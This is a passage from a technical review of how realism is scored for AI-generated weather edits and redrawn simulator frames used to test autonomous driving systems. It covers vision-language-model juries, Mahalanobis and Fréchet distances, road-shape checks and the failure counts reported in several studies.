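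The close match between scores on real and edited images is better evidence than a high rating that the edits did not distort the results. However, each score on real photographs comes from 75 images and has a standard error of five to six percentage points. The models also received the car's recent motion and a navigation command with the full edited set, but only the picture with the real photographs, so the close match may be partly luck. Other researchers cannot repeat the comparison because Tang and colleagues are not allowed to release the real images.

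## Scoring realism: a 2026 comparison of weather edits

People can't rate thousands of images every time a team changes its image generator, so Ruck and colleagues, of the London firm Advai, used three vision-language models instead. They compared the models' votes with a statistical measure of how far the edited images were from real bad-weather photographs. The best generative editor received 94.8% of the models' votes, against 26.3% for the best rule-based library. The two measures gave very different results for night scenes, and the researchers did not have people check either one.

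### Two libraries and four generative editors

The study started from 40 clear-day photographs in ACDC, the driving dataset that Agnihotri and colleagues also used. The dataset's makers drove through Switzerland, recorded the same scenes in normal and bad conditions, and kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness (*ACDC*, 2021).

The rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations, apply fixed operations to the pixels. They add random noise for rain and snow, change the brightness for fog, and darken the image with a gamma adjustment for night. The generative editors produce a new image from a photograph and a written instruction. Ruck and colleagues used four of them: Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI. They instructed the editors to keep the image identical apart from the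 new condition, and for fog they specified light fog that thickens with distance.

Each of the six tools made fog, rain, snow and night versions of all 40 photographs, for a total of 960 images. Ruck and colleagues left control over severity to future work, so the visibility in metres is unknown for all the foggy images.

### The jury's votes

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge saw the original image beside the edited version and answered true or false. The edited image passed only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged, except where the weather would naturally hide something. Ruck and colleagues avoided rating scales because language models tend to bunch their scores around a few values.

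The table gives the share of yes votes. Each figure for a single condition is based on about 120 votes. A few entries come from the published rejection counts.

| Source of the image | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 94.8% |
| Gemini | 92% | 87% | 86% | 96% | 90.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 82% | 86% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Flux | 74% | 66% | 93% | 18% | 62.6% |
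| imgaug | 62% | 19% | 8% | 16% | 26.3% |
| albumentations | 64% | 17% | 3% | 13% | 24.2% |
| Real photographs | 99% | 93% | 92% | 100% | 96.0% |

The libraries won more than half of the votes only on fog, where lower contrast and a grey haze produce much of the effect. One judge still rejected an albumentations image because the fog was uniform across the picture, fading near objects about as much as distant buildings. DeepTest's fog had the same flaw. Averages also hide weaknesses in the generative editors. Flux matched Qwen on snow but did hardly better than the libraries on night edits, where many of its scenes were almost completely black.

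Ruck and colleagues report that the best editor did about 3.6 times as well as the best library, but that ratio depends heavily on which judges are used. Without the Gemini judge, Qwen gets 99.7% and imgaug 38.9%, a ratio of 2.6. With the Gemini judge alone, the figures are 85.0% and 1.3%, a ratio of more than 60. The top four tools rank in the same order in every case, so the ranking depends much less on the choice of judges than the ratio does.

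### Real rain wins only 93.3% of the votes

Ruck and colleagues also showed the judges 40 real photographs of each condition. Real rain won 93.3% of the votes and real snow 91.7%. Qwen's rain won the same share as real rain, and its snow won one more vote out of 120 than real snow.

The paper suggests light rain, patchy snow and wrong labels as possible reasons for the missing votes. Light rain is a weaker explanation than it seems because ACDC kept only stretches of intense weather, although a single frame from a wet drive can still show little visible rain.

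The votes for real and edited images are also hard to compare because the judges faced different tasks. A real photograph only had to look right, but an edited image also had to match its original, which made the test harder for the editors. However, the editors were told to add rain streaks and wet surfaces, and the judges' guidance for rain listed precipitation and wet surfaces as signs to look for. The editors could therefore produce those signs deliberately, while a real photograph shows whatever the weather happened to be. Ruck and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated weather may have raised the editors' scores.

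### The distance from real bad weather

The statistical measure uses CLIP and DINOv3, two networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and Meta trained DINOv3 on images alone. For each condition k, Ruck and colleagues took the lists for real ACDC photographs and calculated their average, μ_k, and a covariance matrix, Σ_k, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance of an edited image x from the real condition is then:

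d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single number, it is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Ruck and colleagues then subtract d₀(x), the same distance calculated from the photographs of all four conditions together:

d_rel(x) = d_k(x) − d₀(x)

Suppose one number describes each image. In real fog it averages 150 with a standard deviation of 10, and in bad weather generally it averages 120 with a standard deviation of 40. An image that scores 180 is 3 standard deviations from the fog average and 1.5 from the general average, so its relative distance is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. An image that scores 155 has a relative distance of 0.5 − 0.875, or about −0.4, so it fits fog better than bad weather generally.

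*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed the subtraction because the plain distance often fails on inputs that closely resemble the reference data. Edited road scenes have this problem because they show the same kinds of street as the real photographs. The subtraction is meant to cancel these shared features so that the remaining distance reflects the weather.

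The table gives average distances, where lower means closer to the real condition.

| Source of the image | CLIP, all conditions | DINOv3, all conditions | CLIP, night | DINOv3, night | Jury's yes votes, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 46.5 | 96.8 | 130.3 | 223.8 | 84% |
| Qwen | 53.7 | 85.4 | 185.0 | 216.5 | 96% |
| Gemini | 57.8 | 105.9 | 135.0 | 179.8 | 96% |
| Flux | 99.9 | 144.5 | 219.8 | 188.6 | 18% |
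| imgaug | 201.5 | 307.1 | – | – | 16% |
| albumentations | 299.6 | 379.3 | – | – | 13% |
| Real photographs | 0.2–3.2 | 2.0–3.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 100% |

The jury and the distance both separate the generative editors from the libraries, which is good evidence that the two groups differ. The distance does not settle the order among the leading editors, because it ranks GPT-Image-1 first with CLIP and Qwen first with DINOv3.

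Ruck and colleagues also report ratios of distances, for example that the best edited rain is 45 times as far away as real rain. These ratios mean little because a relative distance can be zero or negative. The real rain photographs averaged 0.2, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.2. An average of 0.1 would have doubled the ratio even if the edited images were the same.

The size of the distances is also uncertain. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the relative distance rests on statistical assumptions and becomes less effective when each input has many dimensions. A DINOv3 list has 1,024 numbers, but the study averaged fewer than 900 reference photographs per condition. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than it has rows has no inverse, so the formula needs a stabilising step, which Ruck and colleagues do not describe.

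They do not report the distances of the 40 unedited photographs either, so we can't tell how far each edit moved its image towards the real condition. An edit at distance 46 is a large improvement if the clear photograph started at 400, but not if it started at 50.

### Night scenes on which the measures disagree

Qwen and Gemini each won 96% of the votes for night, but their night images had very large distances from real ones. Some images that all three judges accepted had distances between 337 and 406, while some of Flux's nearly black images, which all three rejected, had distances of only 92 to 142.

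Ruck and colleagues examined the most extreme disagreements themselves and concluded that the jury is a better guide than the distance. Their examples of black images, which nobody could use to drive, support this. So does an albumentations image with a blue tint and no visible rain, which had a distance of −2.4, closer than the average real rain photograph. The distance evidently responded to the colour of an overcast day.

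The results for the accepted night scenes are harder to interpret. The instruction asked the editors for a darker picture with an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects stay clearly visible. ACDC's night photographs show real night, so part of the large distance may correctly reflect that the edited images show dusk. Testers could use these images for dusk, but using them to check a car's behaviour at night could produce a misleading pass. BSI's design-domain classes treat dusk and night separately.

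### Edits that change the scene

When a judge rejected an image, it gave a written reason. Three language models then classified each reason as an unrealistic look, altered content or both. The table combines the published percentages with the number of rejections, out of about 480 votes per tool.

| Tool | Rejections | Only looked unrealistic | Content altered | Votes citing altered content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
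| Qwen | 25 | 28% | 68% | 17 |
| Gemini | 47 | 58% | 38% | 18 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 68 | 18% | 77% | 52 |
| Flux | 179 | 78% | 20% | 36 |
| imgaug | 353 | 98% | 2% | 6 |
| albumentations | 364 | 82% | 17% | 63 |

Ruck and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the libraries keep the content but look fake, while the best generative editors look real but change the content. This fits imgaug, Qwen and GPT-Image-1, but not Gemini, the second-best editor, whose edits failed more often for looking fake than for changing the content. Albumentations, though a library, drew the most complaints about content. One of its snow images was so overexposed that most of the detail was lost.

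For a metamorphic test, altered content is a more dangerous fault than obviously fake fog because it can change the correct output. In one of Qwen's foggy scenes, the judge praised the fog but noticed that a black car and a white van in the middle of the road were missing, not just hidden by the fog.

These figures include only the changes that judges noticed. Ruck and colleagues did not test how often judges miss a change, which they could have done by deliberately deleting vans and counting how many deletions the judges reported. The judges also looked for changes in general and did not measure whether bends in the road kept their curvature. Researchers who redraw the surroundings in a driving simulator compare the road's shape directly.

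### How far to trust a jury of models

The judges agreed only moderately. On edited images, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. Given each judge's rate of yes answers, a kappa of 0.37 means Claude and Gemini agreed on about two thirds of the images.

Kappa was even lower on real photographs, at 0.13 to 0.33, which Ruck and colleagues attribute to different thresholds for realism. Much of the drop comes from kappa's correction for chance agreement. Claude accepted 96.9% of the real photographs and GPT-4o 91.9%, so the two models would agree on 89% by chance. Their kappa of 0.19 corresponds to actual agreement of about 91%, slightly more than their 88% on edited images.

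The Gemini judge accepted 99.4% of the real photographs and 43.8% of the edited ones. Ruck and colleagues suggest that it may be especially sensitive to signs of editing. But the question about edited images called them "augmentations", while the question about real photographs did not, and that label may have made Gemini stricter. A blind test that mixed real and edited images and asked the same question about each could separate the two explanations.

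They also found no favouritism towards a judge's own company, and they call Gemini self-critical because it gave Google's edits lower marks than the jury average. But Gemini also marked down other companies' edits, and it was stricter with OpenAI's than with Google's. Google's edits won 74% of Gemini's votes, against 98% from the other two judges, and OpenAI's won 63%, against 98%.

Agreement among models would not prove them right, since they may share blind spots. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports lower agreement on synthetic street scenes than on photographs for every model tested, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Ruck and colleagues cite a survey in which model scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.94 with human ratings of edited images, but warn that this result covers general image editing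 and may not apply to weather in road scenes. They recommend using the jury to rank tools, not as an absolute measure of quality.

They left people out because of the cost of collecting the thousands of judgements needed to compare many tools and conditions. Checking the jury of models against people would take far fewer. Tang and colleagues had five people rate 325 real and edited images blind, and a sample of that size would show how often the models' verdicts match people's.

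The wording of the question also limits what a verdict covers. The two model judges in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) were instructed to say whether a driver could plausibly meet the exact scene and to ignore compression artefacts and sensor noise. That is sensible for judging whether the scene could exist, but a yes does not show that the picture resembles what a camera would record.

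### Why a score for a set cannot certify one image

The most common score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a distributional metric, meaning that it measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The FID compares the averages, μ, and the covariance matrices, Σ, of the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

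FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A score of zero means the two sets have the same average and the same spread.

One absurd image hardly affects the score. If each image is represented by a single number, and 1,000 generated images have the same average and spread as the real set, replacing one with an image 10 standard deviations from the average raises the FID from 0 to about 0.0024. Shifting all 1,000 images by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice, raises it by 0.0025. A tester who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart, even though the first set contains a worthless test image.

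The FID also ignores which edited image belongs to which source. If a file error swapped the foggy versions of a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend, the FID would stay the same because the set would contain the same pictures, but both metamorphic tests would compare images of different roads. The relative Mahalanobis distance scores each image separately, but it doesn't use the source either. Of the measures in the Advai study, only the jury compares an edit with its original.

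Even as a score for sets, the FID has known weaknesses:

- It describes each set only by its average and covariance, as if the numbers followed a bell curve. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example in which a mixture of four bell curves and a single one have an FID of 0, although the distributions differ.
- It comes out too high for small sets. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows an estimate of about 8.1 from 10,000 images that was still falling towards zero as the number of images grew.
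- Its makers advise using more than 2,048 images, according to *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020), which also describes a way to calculate it from fewer. The 40 images per tool and condition in the Advai study would be far too few for a stable score.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats the bias from small image sets as a practical problem that can change how generators compare. The metric remains popular partly because its value rose as researchers deliberately damaged images, and because it agreed with human judgement in its creators' experiments.

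### Thirteen metrics and two driving tasks

A realism score would be useful to testers if images with better scores made a driving system behave more as it does on real images. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this holds for 13 metrics. Three, including the FID, score whole sets of images, and the other ten compare a single image with a matching reference.

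The researchers used CycleGAN and pix2pix, a network that learns from matched pairs, to make simulator images look like photographs. They saved each network after roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, which gave six sets of translated images of varying quality for each task. They ran YOLOv3, a vehicle detector, on 1,064 scenes that each had a real KITTI photograph and a simulated copy. They ran DAVE-2, a steering network, on 197 hand-matched pairs from a small indoor track for a model car.

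The FID's correlation with the system's prediction error was 0.24 for vehicle detection and 0.64 for lane keeping. The kernel inception distance, which uses the same kind of features, had a correlation of 0.54 on both tasks. With six sets of images per task, each correlation was probably calculated from about six points, in which case even 0.64 could easily arise by chance.

The single-image metrics could correlate with errors in opposite directions on different tasks. For lane keeping with CycleGAN, a larger pixel difference from the real photograph went with larger steering errors, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.45. For vehicle detection with pix2pix, a larger pixel difference went with smaller errors, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.35. Discarding the images with the largest pixel differences would therefore improve the lane-keeping test but spoil the vehicle-detection test.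 Lambertenghi and Stocco conclude that none of the existing metrics works consistently across tasks.

They then built a metric for each task by retraining a segmentation network and comparing only the class that matters most (vehicles for the detector, road for the steering network). It correlated with prediction error in the expected direction for every generator, at 0.15 to 0.57 for detection and 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. These correlations are still modest, as even 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation in the errors. But the metric suits metamorphic testing because it detects changes that affect the label. Comparing the vehicle pixels in Qwen's foggy scene with those in its source would have shown that the van was missing, although the tester would still have to decide whether real fog of that density would hide it.

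### Does the system rely on the same features?

In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can give the same output on a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. A car might steer left in the real scene because of a pedestrian and in the synthetic one because of a road sign. The synthetic test would then show nothing about how the car reacts to pedestrians.

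Their measure, decisive-feature fidelity, compares the parts of each image that determine the output:

1. For each image, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of pixels that it must replace to change the system's output. The result is a map of the decisive regions.
2. The algorithm repeats the search with different random seeds and averages the maps, because a single search gives noisy results.
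3. Safaei and colleagues reduce both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculate the mean squared difference between them.
4. The synthetic image passes if the difference is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 90% or 95% of a calibration set passes.

Because of that last step, the pass rate describes how an image compares with other synthetic images, not how close it is to reality. If most of the calibration images were poor, a poor image would still pass.

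Safaei and colleagues used 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and simulated copies, with a steering network and two outputs of the YOLOP network, drivable area and lane lines. On the held-out pairs, agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement between decisive regions, with correlations of −0.21, −0.09 and 0.13. Some of this weakness may come from noise in the maps of these regions, which they list as a limitation.

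In the clearest example, a single pair of images, tuning the image generator to match the real drivable area more closely cut the output error by 74% but increased the difference between the decisive regions by 16%. Tuning for the decisive regions as well gave the same output error and limited that increase to 7%. Over all held-out pairs, the combined tuning reduced this difference by 0.064 for steering but only 0.008 for lane lines.

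Safaei and colleagues say that strict matching with one real photograph suits simulated copies of real scenes, but may be undesirable when a tester deliberately changes the weather. A good steering model should rely more on nearby lane markings in fog than on a clear day, so the image regions that most affect its output should shift. Comparing the foggy edit with its clear source would penalise this correct behaviour.

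A fairer test would compare the foggy edit with a real foggy photograph of the same place. ACDC contains such pairs, but Ruck and colleagues drew their 40 clear images at random and did not compare their edits with the matching bad-weather photographs. A tester could run the driving system on the clear photograph, the edit and the real foggy photograph, and count how often the edit and the real fog lead to the same verdict. Some mismatches would come from differences in traffic and daylight between recordings rather than from the edit. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) sets a similar standard for simulated rain, which should both resemble real rain and degrade perception in the same pattern.

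### Scoring generated driving video

Driving world models are networks that generate whole videos of traffic, which are harder to score than single edits because errors can also appear over time. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured these models on 24 dimensions, which cover the look of the video, the 3D scene that software can reconstruct from it, the behaviour of a driving planner inside it, the accuracy of perception models trained on real data, and human ratings.

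One measure is the Fréchet video distance, which applies the FID formula to features of short videos. The table lists it alongside the scores of a 3D object detector and a 3D tracker on videos from the same generators.

| Generator | Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 3D detection | 3D tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58 | 33.2% | 15.3% |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 22.0% | 6.9% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 30.9% | 13.3% |
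| X-Scene | 180 | 29.9% | 8.8% |
| DreamForge | 190 | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| MagicDrive | 222 | 22.4% | 7.9% |
| Empirical maximum | – | 44.7% | 36.3% |

OpenDWM has the worst detection and tracking scores, but it has the second-best video distance, and its videos received the highest human rating for realism, 2.76 out of 10. Liang and colleagues suggest that OpenDWM learned from several datasets and therefore matches the detector's training data less closely. If so, the low scores depend as much on the detector as on the videos.

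The empirical maximum is presumably the score on real video. If so, detection scores on OpenDWM's videos are half those on real video before anyone adds fog or a pedestrian. A test that compares real source video with generated video, as *AutoMT* does, would wrongly count much of this loss as detector error.

The planner results show a similar gap between single predictions and continuous driving. On generated video, the planner's predicted path had an average error of 0.53 to 0.58, close to the maximum's 0.51. When the planner controlled the car and so determined the next frames, it completed only 7% to 14% of the route before a collision, a drift off the road or a timeout. Liang and colleagues blame the generated worlds, but they give no corresponding figure for real or conventionally simulated surroundings, so weaknesses in the planner may have caused some of the failures.

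Unlike the jury in the Advai study, Liang and colleagues' automatic scorer learned from human ratings. Ten annotators spent more than 930 hours in total producing 26,808 scores with written reasons, which were used to train a vision-language model. Liang and colleagues report that the model's scores on videos from an unfamiliar generator align strongly with people's, and support this mainly with examples. The ratings cover realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour, so training on them does not teach a model to notice when a van in the source clip is missing from the edited one.

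## Diffusion-generated surroundings inside a driving simulator

When a generative model produces the whole drive, as in the last group of tests, a crash may result from the model's unrealistic physics rather than from a fault in the driving system. Baresi and colleagues avoid this by using an ordinary simulator for the road, the car and the physics, and generative models only to redraw the camera images. The simulator renders a frame, a generative model changes the surroundings to a desert or a street in Paris, and the driving model steers using the redrawn frame. The simulator then moves the car and renders the next frame. The metamorphic relation is that the car should stay on the road when the scenery changes. As in the earlier closed-loop tests, the car fails if it leaves its lane or collides with something.

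The metamorphic relation is a fair test only while the redrawn frame shows the same road as the simulator, because a model that follows a wrongly drawn bend will drive off the simulated road.

### Three ways to redraw a frame

Baresi and colleagues compare three methods based on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by a text:

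- Instruction editing gives the model the frame and a command such as "change season to autumn". The model can alter any pixel, including the road. One setting controls how closely the result follows the frame, and another how strongly it follows the command. Too much weight on the command can distort the road, and too much on the frame can leave the scene almost unedited.
- Inpainting repaints everything except the road. The simulator supplies the exact outline of the road, so its pixels stay as they were. But the road also keeps its original lighting, so a night landscape may surround a road in daylight.
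- Inpainting with refinement tries to blend the two parts. It adds noise to the inpainted image and has a second model remove it, guided by the text and by the edges in the original frame. This step can change the road again, though the edges help to hold it in place.

### Comparing the road in both images

To catch edits that change the road, the software uses a segmentation network to mark the road pixels in the original and edited frames. It compares the two masks with OC-TSS (One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation), the single-class measure that Lambertenghi and Stocco developed for translated images. Here the score runs from 0 for completely different roads to 1 for identical ones. The software discards any image that scores below 0.9, and the diffusion model generates another.

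Baresi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 using 150 simulator images, which they sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They compared scores within and between these groups and inspected a sample of accepted and rejected images. They cared more about rejecting images where the road turns the wrong way than about keeping every good image.

This calibration provides little evidence about smaller changes, because it puts gentle and sharp left turns in the same group. If the score works like the usual overlap measure, the shared road area divided by the combined area, a road 8 metres wide could shift sideways by about 40 centimetres and still pass. A car that kept its place on the pictured road would then be about 40 centimetres out of position on the simulated one. The 150 images were also unedited, so they don't show how well the network finds the road in a dust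 storm.

In the published results, the check accepted as valid about 52% of the images from instruction editing, 88% from inpainting with refinement and over 99% from plain inpainting. The rate for plain inpainting is high almost by design, because the method doesn't change the road and the check examines only the road.

### What the 3% counts

Baresi and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. After they had excluded participants who failed control questions, 35 remained, 10 from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 25 personal contacts. The first survey showed 108 pairs of images and asked whether both showed the same road, judging by its shape and the direction of the turn. Each method contributed 18 pairs that the check had accepted and 18 that it had rejected. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

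| | People saw the same road | People saw different roads |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The reported 3% of false positives is 3 of these 87 pairs. A tester needs to know the share of accepted images that show a different road, which is 3 of 51, or 6%. With so few images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The paper does not say which method produced the three bad images. If all three came from instruction editing, about 17% of that method's accepted images were unfair tests.

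The check also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs in which people saw the same road. Baresi and colleagues treat these rejections as lost time, since the model has to generate another image, but discarding the pairs may also hide genuine failures.

In the second survey, people rated the realism of single images from the three methods, the unedited simulator and real roads on a scale of 1 to 5. They found instruction editing clearly less realistic than the two inpainting methods, and inpainting with refinement slightly more realistic than plain inpainting.

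### A faster network copies the edits

A diffusion model needs between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per frame. A drive of 2,000 steps takes 15.7 minutes without edits and 53 to 77 minutes with them. Instruction editing is the fastest method per image but led to the longest drive times, because the check rejected almost half of its images. Diffusion models treat each frame separately, so a lake beside the road in one frame may be a hill in the next.

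Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN for each condition and method on 2,000 simulator frames and their edited versions. This is knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. The CycleGAN redraws a frame in 12 milliseconds and lengthens the drive by only 2%. It applies the same learned changes to every frame, so similar frames should look similar after editing. But it doesn't use earlier frames, and the paper gives no measurement of how steady the scenery is from one frame to the next.

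The copying weakens the link between the surveys and the driving results, because people judged images from the diffusion models, while the drives that took only 2% longer used the CycleGAN's copies. A CycleGAN redraws the whole frame, so it can change road pixels that inpainting is guaranteed to preserve. The method also applies the road check during the drive, but the paper does not report how many copies failed it or what the car received when one did.

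### 600 failures

The experiment used the Udacity simulator and four lane-keeping models, which were DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer one based on a vision transformer. Baresi and colleagues chose nine conditions by how far their images lay from the training data, measured by the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were close, autumn, desert and winter scenes were in between, and dust storm, forest and night scenes were far away. Running each model in each condition with each of the three methods gave 108 simulations. The table shows totals of the published counts of collisions and lane departures.

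| Method | Close to training data | In between | Far from training data | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

The claim of 20 times more failures compares the total under generated conditions with the 31 failures caused by the simulator's own conditions. The paper does not report how many drives produced those 31. If each of the four models drove in four of the simulator's conditions, the 16 drives would average 1.9 failures each, compared with 5.6 per drive under generated conditions, a ratio of about 3. The two inpainting methods averaged about 2.6 failures per drive, and instruction editing averaged 11.4.

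More than two thirds of the failures come from the method that people found least realistic. Its images were also the furthest from the training data, with reconstruction errors of up to 0.218, compared with at most 0.082 for the other two methods. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the low realism and the distance from the training data both contributed to the high count, and they acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the models. The 189 failures from inpainting are more credible, although they also come from CycleGAN copies.

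The 69 failures in sunny, summer and afternoon scenes are notable because the scenery there is close to what the models had trained on. Some may be faults in the models that new scenery exposed, and others may come from the redrawing itself. The paper reports no control run on redrawn but otherwise unedited frames to separate the two.

A higher failure count does not mean more faults either. With instruction editing, Epoch failed 80 times in the three conditions furthest from its training data, in 35 of the track's 40 sectors, and its steering was less than half as jerky as in normal conditions. A model that steers smoothly off the road almost everywhere has probably stopped responding to the road, so the 80 failures probably reflect a single weakness. Failures in sectors where the simulator's own conditions caused none are more informative, and Baresi and colleagues also found some of these.

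Retraining gives some independent evidence that the edited images are useful. The researchers trained the models further on the original and edited images, then tested them in the simulator's own conditions. Failures fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. The simulator renders its weather without a diffusion model, so the models had learned more than the quirks of one generator. However, the baseline was small, and the paper does not compare these results with those from the same amount of extra training on the original images alone.

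### The decision to leave out rain and snow

Baresi and colleagues removed conditions that might change the correct driving action, such as snow and rain, which affect a tyre's grip. This left 52 conditions, including seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. Removing those conditions avoids many false failure reports like those DeepRoad's snow could cause. It also means that the 600 failures provide no evidence about snow and rain, two of the conditions in which drivers most need help.

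The boundary is inconsistent. Fog, smoke and dust storms are still on the list, although drivers should slow down when they can see less. Winter is one of the nine conditions tested, and an image model prompted for a winter scene may well add snow. The simulator's own conditions include rain and snow, so the 31 failures and the 600 cover different weather.

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used Stable Diffusion to add snow to frames recorded in the Udacity simulator. They required the output to stay within a tolerance, even though the snow partly hid the road, and treated each violation as a warning of a crash. The warnings caught 141 of 196 crashes, with 72 false alarms, so 66% of them were right, compared with 37% for one of the SelfOracle detectors.

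That comparison is uneven because the snow relation was tested on only 480 cases without a crash, and the detector on 3,142. At the same false alarm rate of 15%, the snow relation would have given about 471 false alarms on the larger set, and only 23% of its warnings would have been right. A good warning rate shows that the model tends to be unstable on edited frames shortly before it crashes, but not that snow leaves the correct steering unchanged.

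A closed-loop simulator offers another way to include snow. A tester could reduce the simulated tyres' grip whenever the picture shows a snowy road, and count only crashes and departures from the road as failures. The car could then steer differently or slow down without failing the test.

### What a road-shape check misses

Two frames can have identical road masks and still require different driving. The mask separates road from background, so a generator could erase or double the centre line without changing the mask. The driving model may treat a painted shadow across the lane as an edge, even though the road's outline stays the same. A small car painted in the distance removes only a few road pixels, so the frame could pass the 0.9 threshold although the simulated road is empty. The generator can also add a speed limit sign beside the road, which matters for a model that controls speed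 but not for one that only keeps its lane.

A steering model may not rely on the road even when the road shape matches. Lambertenghi and Stocco also measured how much the image regions that most influenced the steering model differed from the road. OC-TSS was almost unrelated to this error for five of their six image generators (correlations between −0.16 and 0.10). For the sixth, the correlation was −0.45, which is in the wrong direction.

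When Baresi and colleagues moved to CARLA, a simulator with city traffic, they protected and compared pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road. They tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with lidar, in ten scenarios. InterFuser committed no infractions and had no collisions on the original frames, but on the edited frames it ran 25 red lights and hit vehicles three times.

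The red-light cases may not be faults. The check compares the area that a traffic light occupies, which is the same whether the light is red or green. If the CycleGAN dulled or recoloured a lamp, the image would pass, the car might reasonably drive on, and the simulator would still record an infraction. The paper does not report checking the colours. The lidar data are also unedited, so the cameras may show a forest where the lidar measures buildings. Baresi and colleagues consider the two consistent because the edits preserve the objects that matter for driving.

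### Generating every frame during the drive

Newer systems generate the entire camera view as the car drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that takes a first image, a text prompt describing the weather and light, its own recent frames, and a simple drawing of the lanes and vehicles at their current positions. A separate simulator, AlpaSim, handles traffic and physics, much as in Baresi and colleagues' design. Prompting for snow therefore changes the picture but not, by itself, the car's grip.

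To check whether such frames give believable results, the NVIDIA team drove four systems through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, a renderer built from recordings of the real scenes. The four systems ranked in the same order with both, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. This is limited evidence, because three of the four were the same system with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The test also compared OmniDreams with another simulator and did not include scenes whose weather had been changed by text.

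Generated frames also get worse during a drive. The model learns partly from recorded video but must build on its own output during a test, a mismatch that *HelloWorld* (2026) also describes for its driving model. In OmniDreams, the Fréchet video distance from real driving rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds, even after extra training to prevent drift. A failure in the eighteenth second is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the driving system than one in the third. The systems could revise their plans only every 0.53 seconds, to match the blocks in which the model generates video. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in that time, so the test setup may cause some late reactions. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a generator that works frame by frame instead.

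Results from robotics suggest caution about passes as well as failures. *WorldGym* (2025) tested robot control systems inside a video model. The tests ranked the systems correctly but overestimated how well unusual actions would turn out. A video model might similarly show a car recovering from a swerve that would in reality end in a ditch. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a 2026 survey, adds that agreement between generated and real tests depends on which systems researchers compare, since a new system may exploit an error in the video model.

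The most direct check is to repeat the test in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes robot tests in which an image editor added objects or coloured cloths to a scene, and the researchers then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. Testers can't recreate a dust storm on a public road this way, but they can compare generated and real drives in ordinary conditions.

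*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A DAVE-2 model completed all three drives there in a real car. In a CARLA copy of the street, it failed all three times, after 20% to 23% of the route. When the researchers kept the CARLA copy but rendered its frames from photographs of the real street, the model completed all three drives, so the failures in the plain simulator came from its images. Even with these frames, the car was outside the intended driving corridor for 67% of the recorded positions, by about half a metre on average, so the match with reality was still loose. The study covered one street with three drives per setting, which is too little to show how common these results are elsewhere.

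## Changing the simulated scene instead of the image

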